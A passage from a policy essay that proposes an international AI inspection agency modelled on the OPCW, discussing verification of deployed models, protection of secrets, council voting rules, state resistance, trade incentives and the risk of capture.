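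The 108 hours would also give the company time to swap the model for a weaker copy. Chemical inspectors face a similar problem, so they use their own equipment to confirm that they have reached the right site, and they monitor vehicles leaving it. AI inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the model they were testing with that of the model customers were using.

An inspection could limit which secrets are exposed. The inspectors would need the company's test records and a version of the model without safeguards, but they could use both on the company's own computers, so the model's weights would not leave the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can limit laboratory analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. The agency could likewise tell B whether the model had crossed the threshold and leave out any answers that would help to make a pathogen.

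B might complain only to delay a rival's product. As at the OPCW, the council could reject a frivolous request within 12 hours and consider making B pay for the inspection. The model could also stay on sale in the meantime with only its help in advanced biology switched off. EU food law allows provisional restrictions of this kind while scientists gather more evidence, if the restrictions are proportionate and officials review them within a reasonable time.

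The agency would need different rules from the OPCW's for what happens after the inspection. The experts' finding should stand unless 31 council members vote to overturn it, with A and B still excluded. A's allies could vote, but they would need to persuade most of the neutral members too.

### Would the leading states accept it?

States might refuse to join an agency with inspectors. When the UN appointed its scientific panel on AI, the American delegate said, according to the Inquirer, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". That panel can only summarise research, so an agency with inspectors would meet even stronger resistance.

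The best counterexample is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States, China and Russia all accepted inspections that they cannot veto. But they had agreed to give up chemical weapons, while they are racing to build better AI. And the 1998 American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection by deciding that it may threaten national security, even though the convention gives the United States no such veto.

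A bargain over trade seems more promising. The nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept any safeguards. *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a page by the British nuclear regulator ONR, explains that they offered some to answer fears that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Countries that buy AI could similarly admit only models the agency had inspected. That would leave out models that a developer uses only at home, which may be its most capable, but it would cover those that foreigners use most. Even if both AI powers stayed out, the agency could test open-weight models.

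The other common objection is that somebody would capture the agency. Its staff might hope for jobs at the companies they inspect, or a group of allied states might control its council. According to Kohanets, in *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028*, Ukraine won a seat on the OPCW's Council in November 2025, while Russia failed to win one for the third time in a row. The members may have had good reasons, but Russia can now object that its opponents choose who judges it. An AI agency could reserve seats for each region and for states without a frontier developer, so that one election could not shut out a whole side.

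Waiting periods like EFSA's and limits on length of service would help with the staff. The OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years, which gives them less time to grow close to the people they inspect. But the OPCW also loses their experience, and in November 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. An AI agency might have to make the same exception sooner, because so few people know how to test a frontier model and the developers can pay them more.
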